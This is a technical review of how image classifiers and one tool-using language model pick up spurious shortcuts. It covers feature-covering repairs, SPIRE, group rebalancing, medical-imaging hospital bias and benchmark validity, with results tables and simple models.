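The experiments in Alavi's 2026 paper are the most systematic because they covered different sets of features in the same images and tested every group. They also tested the margin rule, which predicts a loss where the newly covered feature had pointed to the right answer and an uncovered feature points to the wrong one.

The first tests used the cat and dog photographs from the experiment with faulty edits. Each of their four artificial shortcuts (a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and faint stripes) agreed with the label in 95% of the training images. Alavi edited every training image, trained networks with each of the 16 possible sets of shortcuts covered, and tested them on all 16 groups.

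Covering one more shortcut changed accuracy significantly in 371 of 512 comparisons, and 97.6% of these changes were in the direction the rule predicted. Where the rule predicted a loss, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points.

If every misleading shortcut in a group is already covered, covering another shortcut was predicted not to affect that group, but accuracy fell by an average of 8.5 points. Most of this drop came from covering the last remaining shortcut, which lowered accuracy by 24.5 points. The prediction depended on the main feature always being clear. Without shortcuts, however, the network could tell cats from dogs only about 73% of the time, and the last shortcut had been supplying the right answer on photographs where the network could not recognise the animal.

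The repairs generally did not make the networks more sensitive to the shortcuts that remained. Changing a shortcut that the repair did not cover moved the network's score by an average of 5.27, compared with 5.50 before any repair, though the scale of the scores varies between runs. The clear exception was one of five runs, in which reliance moved to the stripes. Randomising them moved the original network's score by only 0.08, but by 2.97 after a repair covered the other three shortcuts.

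### Bird photographs with a watermark

A more realistic test used the bird photographs with watermarks, in which the background agreed with the label 95% of the time and the watermark 90%. The network was pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy averaged over five runs, grouped by which features were misleading.

| Covered | Only background misleading | Only watermark misleading | Both misleading |
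|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | – | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | – | 85.8% |
| Both | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.2% |

Covering the background lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on images where only the watermark was misleading, but raised it by 26.9 points on images where both the watermark and the background were. When the two kinds of background are weighted equally, accuracy on images with a misleading watermark rose from 81.9% to about 93.5%. This rise would be surprising if the network had come to rely much more on the watermark.

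### Eight shortcuts with four covered

Alavi then added four more shortcuts to the cat and dog photographs and covered only the original four. In the 15 groups where only uncovered shortcuts were misleading, average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. Eleven of these groups lost accuracy significantly and none gained. The other four groups each had a single misleading shortcut, which the remaining shortcuts could outweigh.

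Covering the new shortcuts instead similarly lowered average accuracy from 98.0% to 48.6% on groups where only the original shortcuts were misleading. The problem would not have shown up in ordinary test accuracy, which was 99.2% with the original four covered and 98.7% with the new four covered.

The experiment also confirmed that a search based on changed answers can stop too soon. Randomising any one of the eight shortcuts changed at most 1.3% of the original network's answers, and the search found none in three of five runs. A search based on changes in the network's score found all eight in every run.

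Alavi's comparison on UrbanCars confirmed part of Li and colleagues' result. JTT narrowed the background gap from 8.3 points to 1.2 but widened the co-object gap from 10.1 to 16.4. Sebra, which also infers which images follow a shortcut, narrowed the background gap and widened the co-object gap to 14.8, though its results varied widely between runs. Retraining the last layer on data balanced for both features narrowed the background gap to 4.8 points and the co-object gap to 3.4. Exact edits of both features narrowed them to 0.5 and 2.1.

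### Single groups and the worst group

When a repair neutralises one feature and leaves another in use, accuracy in individual groups falls fairly consistently, but the size of the drop varies much more. In Li and colleagues' eight tests with labels for one feature, accuracy where only the other feature was misleading fell by between 3 and 49 points. The drop of about 4 points on bird photographs may have been small because the network could recognise the birds well without the background. The cat and dog networks, which had no earlier training, recognised the animals poorly, and their accuracy fell far more.

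Accuracy in the worst group usually rises or stays the same. In UrbanCars, accuracy was about 29% after ordinary training when both features were misleading. All eight repairs that used one set of labels raised it to between 31% and 70%, though they also widened the gap for the other feature. In Alavi's comparison, JTT raised accuracy in the worst of the eight groups from 20.0% to 71.2%. Worst-group accuracy stayed at zero, however, when four of eight shortcuts were covered.

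Accuracy did fall in three experiments. Worst-group accuracy fell by almost 4 points when Khani and Liang removed the hair-colour label. On UrbanCars images where both spurious features were misleading, CutMix lowered accuracy from 28.4% to 10.1%. Unlike rebalancing, neither procedure makes a spurious feature independent of the label. Alavi's test with four shortcuts included 32 steps that each covered one more shortcut. Worst-group accuracy fell significantly in two of them, each time by less than a point and from a level below 3%.

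## When does rebalancing improve accuracy on new data?

Rebalancing usually lowers accuracy slightly on data with the old correlation. On other data, it raises accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 30 points. SPIRE's results cover much of this range because Plumb and colleagues tested it on correlations they set themselves, on COCO as collected, and on several other datasets.

### Controlled tests on COCO

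The controlled tests started with 13 pairs of COCO objects that had at least 100 test photographs in each of the four groups. Each training set had 2,000 photographs, with the main object in half of them and the spurious object in half. Across training sets, p, which is P(Main | Spurious), ranged from 0.025 to 0.975. Five pairs were dropped because even a strong correlation had done little or no harm on them. The results are averages over the other eight pairs, with eight training runs for each.

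SPIRE had the highest balanced accuracy of the six methods compared when p was at most 0.2 or at least 0.8. At 0.4 and 0.6, no method made much difference, probably because the weak correlations produced only weak shortcuts. As expected, SPIRE lowered accuracy in Both and raised it in Just Main when p was above 0.5, and did the reverse when p was below 0.5. Randomly removing objects also narrowed the gaps between groups, but lowered balanced accuracy unless p was at least 0.9.

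These averages cover only the pairs on which the network relied on the shortcut. Including the other five pairs would probably have made the gains smaller, since they had little reliance on the shortcut to correct.

### Results on natural data

On the full COCO dataset, the researchers repaired all 29 shortcuts SPIRE had found. For each main object, they retrained its part of the final layer on the edits for all its shortcuts together. The table gives average precision, in percent, before and after SPIRE on this task and three others. Brackets give the standard deviation of the change across training runs.

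| Task | Runs | Original data | Balanced distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 shortcuts in COCO | 8 | 64.1 → 63.7 (0.1) | 46.2 → 47.3 (0.5) |
| Rackets and people | 8 | 93.9 → 92.9 (0.4) | 79.9 → 80.5 (1.3) |
| Runways and streets | 16 | 95.0 → 92.8 (1.6) | 48.9 → 83.2 (7.3) |
| Skin lesions | 8 | 78.3 → 78.8 (4.9) | 71.0 → 76.4 (2.4) |

The average gain on COCO was small but fairly consistent, and balanced precision improved for 21 of the 29 shortcuts. The recall gap shrank by an average of 14.2% and the hallucination gap by 28.1%. Some group accuracies were measured on only about 30 photographs, because the researchers had to search the web for extra test images when a group was too small.

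The racket detector improved by only 0.6 points on the balanced distribution, less than the spread between runs, although its recall gap shrank by 31%. SPIRE-R, the version that edits internal representations, reached 81.0 without losing precision on the original data.

The skin-lesion result is less certain than it looks. The dataset had too few malignant lesions with stickers to measure accuracy on them, so the researchers used edited images for that group, which may favor a network trained on similar edits. The hallucination gap, which shrank by 39%, doesn't involve malignant lesions.

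Plumb and colleagues also tested the repaired COCO network, without further training, on two datasets that show objects in unusual contexts, including only the objects for which SPIRE had found a shortcut. Mean average precision rose from 38.9 to 41.3 on UnRel, with a standard deviation of 1.3, and from 20.3 to 20.7 on SpatialSense, with a standard deviation of 0.5. They consider this notable because a large earlier comparison had found that nothing except training on far more data consistently improved robustness to natural changes in the data. But Shetty and colleagues had gained 4 points on UnRel by removing objects at random, though with a different network and set of objects, so the gain there does not show that SPIRE's calculated group sizes were necessary.

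### Did balancing the artifacts help?

The largest gain, on runways and streets, came on a task where the artifacts remained as strongly correlated with the label as the aeroplanes had been. The gain was large partly because the unrepaired network's precision had dropped so far, from 95.0 on the original data to 48.9 on the balanced distribution. The size of the drop doesn't fully explain the gain, because SPIRE recovered about three quarters of the drop on this task and about the same fraction of a much smaller drop on skin lesions, but only 4% on rackets.

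In the controlled tests with p below 0.5, the artifacts predicted the label perfectly. With p at 0.1, a network could get 340 of the 360 training images right by relying on the artifacts in edited images and the old shortcut in the rest. A final layer can represent this rule by adding up the cues if the network's features encode the artifacts. Yet SPIRE improved accuracy on unedited photographs when p was 0.2 or less, so the networks must have learned something more useful than this rule.

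This suggests that correcting the group sizes can help even if the artifacts are unbalanced, though balancing the artifacts might have raised accuracy further. Plumb and colleagues compared SPIRE with two simpler schemes that also use grey boxes, one covering either object at random and the other covering only the main object. SPIRE had the best balanced accuracy and recall gap, while the other two did somewhat better on the hallucination gap. But the three schemes produce different group sizes and different artifacts, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

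The other experiments don't isolate the effect of the artifacts either. A direct test would keep the group sizes fixed. In the example of 200 photographs with p at 0.9, one could add 80 photographs from Both to Just Main, with a grey box covering the person in each, and 80 photographs from Neither to Just Spurious, with a person pasted into each. The group sizes and the number of edited images would be the same as with SPIRE, but every image with a grey box would contain a racket and no image with a pasted person would. Any difference in accuracy between models trained on the two sets would then come from the artifacts.

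### How strong the correlation has to be

SPIRE's lack of effect at 0.4 and 0.6 fits a theoretical result from November 2026. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, asked whether exact balance is the only good choice of group sizes. In their model, a classifier receives noisy measurements of the main and spurious features. The numbers m₁ and m₂ describe how clearly these measurements separate the two values of each feature, and τ is the weight on the spurious feature relative to the main one. If the classes are equal and the correlation is the same in both, accuracy is

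Φ((m₁ + τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂))

where the spurious feature agrees with the label, and

Φ((m₁ − τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂))

where it disagrees. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

With m₁ = m₂ = 2 and balanced data, τ is zero and accuracy is 92.1% in every group. Pan and colleagues calculated the average group accuracy for 117,649 combinations of group sizes, and the top tenth all reached at least 91.8%. Many unequal combinations therefore have nearly the same average accuracy as exact balance.

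The paper does not tabulate accuracy by correlation strength, but the figures below follow from its model when the classes are equal.

| Training images in which the spurious feature agrees with the label | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 65% | 91.8% | 89.6% |
| 80% | 90.4% | 85.3% |
| 95% | 84.1% | 70.9% |
| 100% | 73.9% | 50.0% |

A weak correlation reduces accuracy only slightly, and most of the loss occurs as the correlation approaches 100%. Worst-group accuracy falls earlier than average accuracy. At a 65% correlation, average group accuracy is 0.3 points below its value on balanced data, while worst-group accuracy is 2.5 points lower. The model is based on the best possible linear classifier for the training distribution, so it leaves out memorisation and other effects of limited data. Pan and colleagues also trained networks with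 343 combinations of group sizes on each of four image and text datasets, and again found that some unequal combinations did as well as or better than equal group sizes.

*Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) found a more abrupt change. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter language model that could search the web or run Python code. The training set had 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from searching, and 500 maths problems, which usually benefit from code. The researchers added an irrelevant cue, an instruction to put the final answer between certain tags, and varied how often it appeared with questions suited to searching. They then tested the model on maths problems with and without the cue. The table shows how many percentage points the cue added to the model's search rate on two sets of problems.

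| Cued training examples suited to searching | DeepMath | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

After training without any cue, adding the instruction at test time still raised the search rate by 1.5 to 1.8 points, so the effects at 70% and below are close to this baseline. This suggests that rebalancing may not need to reach 50% to remove most of the shortcut. The threshold is uncertain because the researchers tested only one cue this way, with a single run of 30 training steps at each level.

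Correlation strength also didn't determine whether a shortcut formed. In other runs, every maths problem came with a cue that suggested programming, such as the header of a Python notebook, but these cues had little effect on how often the model ran code for factual questions. Yang and colleagues point out that the model had improved from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but had hardly improved at maths, so it had not learned to use code well enough to associate a cue with doing so. The wording of the cue mattered too. When the programming cues accompanied factual questions instead, they raised the search rate on maths problems by at most 3.5 points, compared with up to 39.2 points for cues that suggested searching.

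Penalising tool calls that another language model labelled unnecessary also removed the shortcut, without rebalancing. With the original cue, the increase in searches on DeepMath fell from 21.7 points to zero, and accuracy on problems with the cue rose from 48.8% to 55.2%.

### The cost of discarding data

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied a correlation between hospital and disease that appears when researchers combine data from two hospitals. They used four public collections of chest X-rays, each from a different hospital system. Pneumonia, for example, appears in 6.8% of the 243,000 images in one collection and 1.3% of the 113,000 in another. An image from the first collection is about five times as likely to show pneumonia, so a network trained on both can use the hospital to help predict the disease.

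Networks can easily recognise which hospital an image came from. One network identified which of the four collections an image belonged to 73% of the time from only the central 8 by 8 pixels. A linear classifier could also distinguish hospitals almost perfectly using the representations of networks trained only to detect disease, including hospitals absent from those networks' training data.

The researchers compared networks trained on images from one hospital with networks trained on images from two. They did this for every ordered pair of hospitals and each of nine diagnostic labels, 108 cases in all. They tested each network on both hospitals and recorded its lowest accuracy among the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis. Adding the second hospital lowered this figure in 47 cases and raised it in 61. The decreases are surprising because the added data came from one of the hospitals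 in the test. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose where guessing the diagnosis from the hospital would give the right answer and fell where it would give the wrong one, as one would expect if the network used the hospital as a shortcut.

Balancing the data meant discarding images without the disease from the hospital where it was rarer, until the disease rates matched. In the pneumonia example, this means discarding about 81% of the smaller collection. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 cases where adding the second hospital had done harm, but the balanced data did better than the original hospital's data alone in only 33 of those 45. Balancing lowered accuracy in 26 of the 61 cases where adding the second hospital had already helped.

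Lost data explains part of this harm. When Compton and colleagues kept the training set the same size with and without balancing, the share of all cases in which balancing hurt fell from just over a quarter to 16%. Balancing helped most where the disease rates had differed most. Predictions from a regression on the size of that difference and the type of disease correlated at 0.74 with the actual changes in accuracy.

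Even so, the gains may not all come from breaking the link with the hospital. Discarding healthy images makes the disease more common in training, which tends to make a network predict it more often. The median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was only 16%, so predicting the disease more often could by itself have made a large difference if the worst group consisted of missed cases. Keeping the total number of images fixed does not control for this effect. The researchers also didn't test reweighting, which would have kept all the images.

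If full balance would require discarding too much data, partial balance is an option. Pan and colleagues used their model to choose unequal group sizes for a set of 9,000 bird images. Oversampling to equal groups barely changed worst-group accuracy, which went from 37.6% to 36.6%. Oversampling to the calculated sizes raised it to 54.1%. Their figures for ordinary undersampling contain an error, since the worst group's accuracy (83.7%) cannot be higher than the average across all groups (77.7%).

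They also changed the group sizes in the small set used for last-layer retraining, keeping its total size fixed. Four existing retraining methods generally kept their worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA when they used the calculated sizes. This could save money where examples from the smallest group are expensive to collect.

### Predicting which groups are sensitive to balance

Alloula and colleagues found a link between how far apart a network represents two groups and how much the groups' shares of the training data matter. This link can guide data collection, because one can measure that distance beforehand.

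They measure separation by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. They compare the groups separately for each label, so a difference in disease rates, for example, does not count as a difference in how the network represents patients.

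Suppose this distance is at most ε for both labels. For a given label, a final layer's accuracy on either group can then differ from its accuracy on both together by at most ε. Two final layers trained with different group shares can each differ by this much, which gives the bound

change in group accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy.

For instance, if ε is 0.03 and overall accuracy differs by 1 point, accuracy on either group can differ by at most 7 points. The theorem applies to networks whose internal representation stays fixed. A large distance allows a large change in accuracy but doesn't guarantee one.

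Experiments support the claim that separated groups are more sensitive to their share of the training data. In one, a network classified red and green handwritten digits as odd or even. The distance between digits below and above 5 was 0.17, about twice the distance between the colours. Accuracy on either range of digits fell sharply as its share of the training data fell, but changing the share of each colour had little effect. Distance also correlated with sensitivity on medical images and online comments. The correlation remained when the researchers retrained whole networks, though it ranged from 0.33 to 0.93.

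Three more familiar factors did not consistently predict sensitivity: how rare the group had been in earlier training, how badly the network did on it, and how unevenly its examples were split between classes. For example, some patients with medical devices made up less than 20% of the earlier training data, but increasing their share later did not improve accuracy on them.

Alloula and colleagues also tried to test cause and effect by penalising separation during the first stage of training. This reduced the distance by about 13%, and the average effect of a group's share on accuracy fell from 0.01 to 0.00. Because the effect was so small to begin with, this is only preliminary support.

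Measuring how well the network separates groups is most useful for ruling out unnecessary balancing. When the network hardly distinguishes the groups, money may be better spent on more data of any kind. The hospitals in Compton and colleagues' study were almost perfectly separable, so the theorem does not guarantee that their shares of the training data could change safely. The estimates are unreliable for small groups because the measured distance tends to be too high when there are few examples.

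### Do benchmarks resemble real data?

Many of the largest gains from rebalancing come from benchmarks in which nearly every example follows the shortcut. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, compared such benchmarks with real datasets using two measures. The magnitude of a bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the overall distribution of labels and their distribution among examples with a particular spurious feature value a:

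KL(P(Y), P(Y | S = a)).

Its prevalence is the share of examples that have any feature value whose magnitude exceeds a chosen threshold.

In the racket example, the magnitude in the set of 200 photographs is about 0.51 for both the presence and the absence of a person, using natural logarithms, but with COCO's actual frequencies it is only about 0.007 for presence and 0.086 for absence. The COCO network still relied heavily on people, so a small magnitude does not rule out a shortcut.

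Kuang and colleagues found that, at a threshold of 0.1, the prevalence was 0.08 for the link between men and skateboards in COCO and 0.15 for the link between race and predicted risk in COMPAS, a dataset of scores from a commercial system that predicts reoffending. The prevalence was 1 in the benchmarks. They also showed mathematically that both values of a two-valued spurious feature can be strongly biased only if the feature is about as common as the label. Objects that appear together in real data rarely meet this condition. In COCO, people appear in 54% of photographs and rackets in 3%.

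This matters especially for methods that rebalance without group labels. One of them, Learning from Failure (LfF), trains a first network to rely on easy features and a second to avoid its mistakes. Each example gets the weight

L₁ / (L₁ + L₂),

where L₁ and L₂ are its losses under the first and second networks. The table shows average accuracy on a balanced test set of coloured digits after training with different kinds of bias.

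| Bias in the training data | Ordinary training | LfF | LfF with shuffled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 70.2% | 93.2% |
| Weak, in few examples | 91.7% | 69.7% | 91.1% |
| Strong, in few examples | 89.8% | 63.3% | 89.1% |
| Strong, in all examples | 53.4% | 64.6% | 68.0% |

LfF helped only in the last case, which resembles the usual benchmarks. If most examples have no biased feature, the first network learns the digits from these examples. Its loss on them is low, so LfF gives them little weight even though they are the most useful. The last column shows Kuang and colleagues' remedy, which shuffles patches of each image when training the first network. This destroys the digit's shape but leaves its colour. The remedy removed almost all of the harm, but ordinary training was still slightly better when the bias was weak or rare.

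Rebalancing with known groups does not have this problem, because if the label and the spurious feature are already independent, every joint-balancing weight is 1 and the training data stay the same.

Benchmarks also disagree with one another. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published results for 22 methods and found that the best one on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a collection of objects in different settings. They suggest measuring how much of a dataset's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation with the statistic

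K = log [P(worst-group labels | reweighted model) / P(worst-group labels | ordinary model)].

K compares two models with the same architecture, one of which weights each example inversely to the size of its group. K is positive if the weighting makes the correct labels in the worst group more probable. It was 2.39 on CelebA and 1.32 on Waterbirds, but −0.15 on MultiNLI and −0.47 on NICO++. The negative value for MultiNLI fits the results of Idrissi and colleagues and of Hill and colleagues, who also found that equal groups were a poor target on that dataset. K rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA, and fell when they added noise to the Waterbirds backgrounds.

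They recommend calculating K for a new dataset and using the method that worked best on the benchmark with the closest K. This matched or beat choosing by average performance in five of eight tests, though the gains were usually about a point or less. K compares a reweighted model with an ordinary one, so it may be more useful as a direct trial of rebalancing. Calculating K requires two training runs and group labels.

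### How much the correlation has to change

As Plumb and colleagues note, even an accurate repair may not be worthwhile if the new data have the same correlation as the old. SPIRE lowered average precision on the original data in three of the four tasks above. On runways and streets, it lost 2.2 points on the original data and gained 34.3 on the balanced distribution. On COCO as a whole, it lost 0.4 points and gained 1.1.

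In Pan and colleagues' model, balancing improves average accuracy on new data once the spurious correlation weakens enough, even if it does not disappear or reverse. Suppose the spurious feature agrees with the label in 95% of the training images. On new images with the same correlation, a classifier trained on these images is right 96.0% of the time, and one trained on balanced data 92.1%. The balanced classifier becomes more accurate once agreement in the new data falls below about 80%. This threshold is about 67% if agreement in training is 80%, and about 58% if it is 65%.

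These figures are based on the assumption that balancing removes no data. If balancing requires discarding most of the training set, as in the pneumonia example, the balanced classifier will probably be less accurate than the model predicts, and the correlation would have to weaken further before rebalancing improved accuracy.
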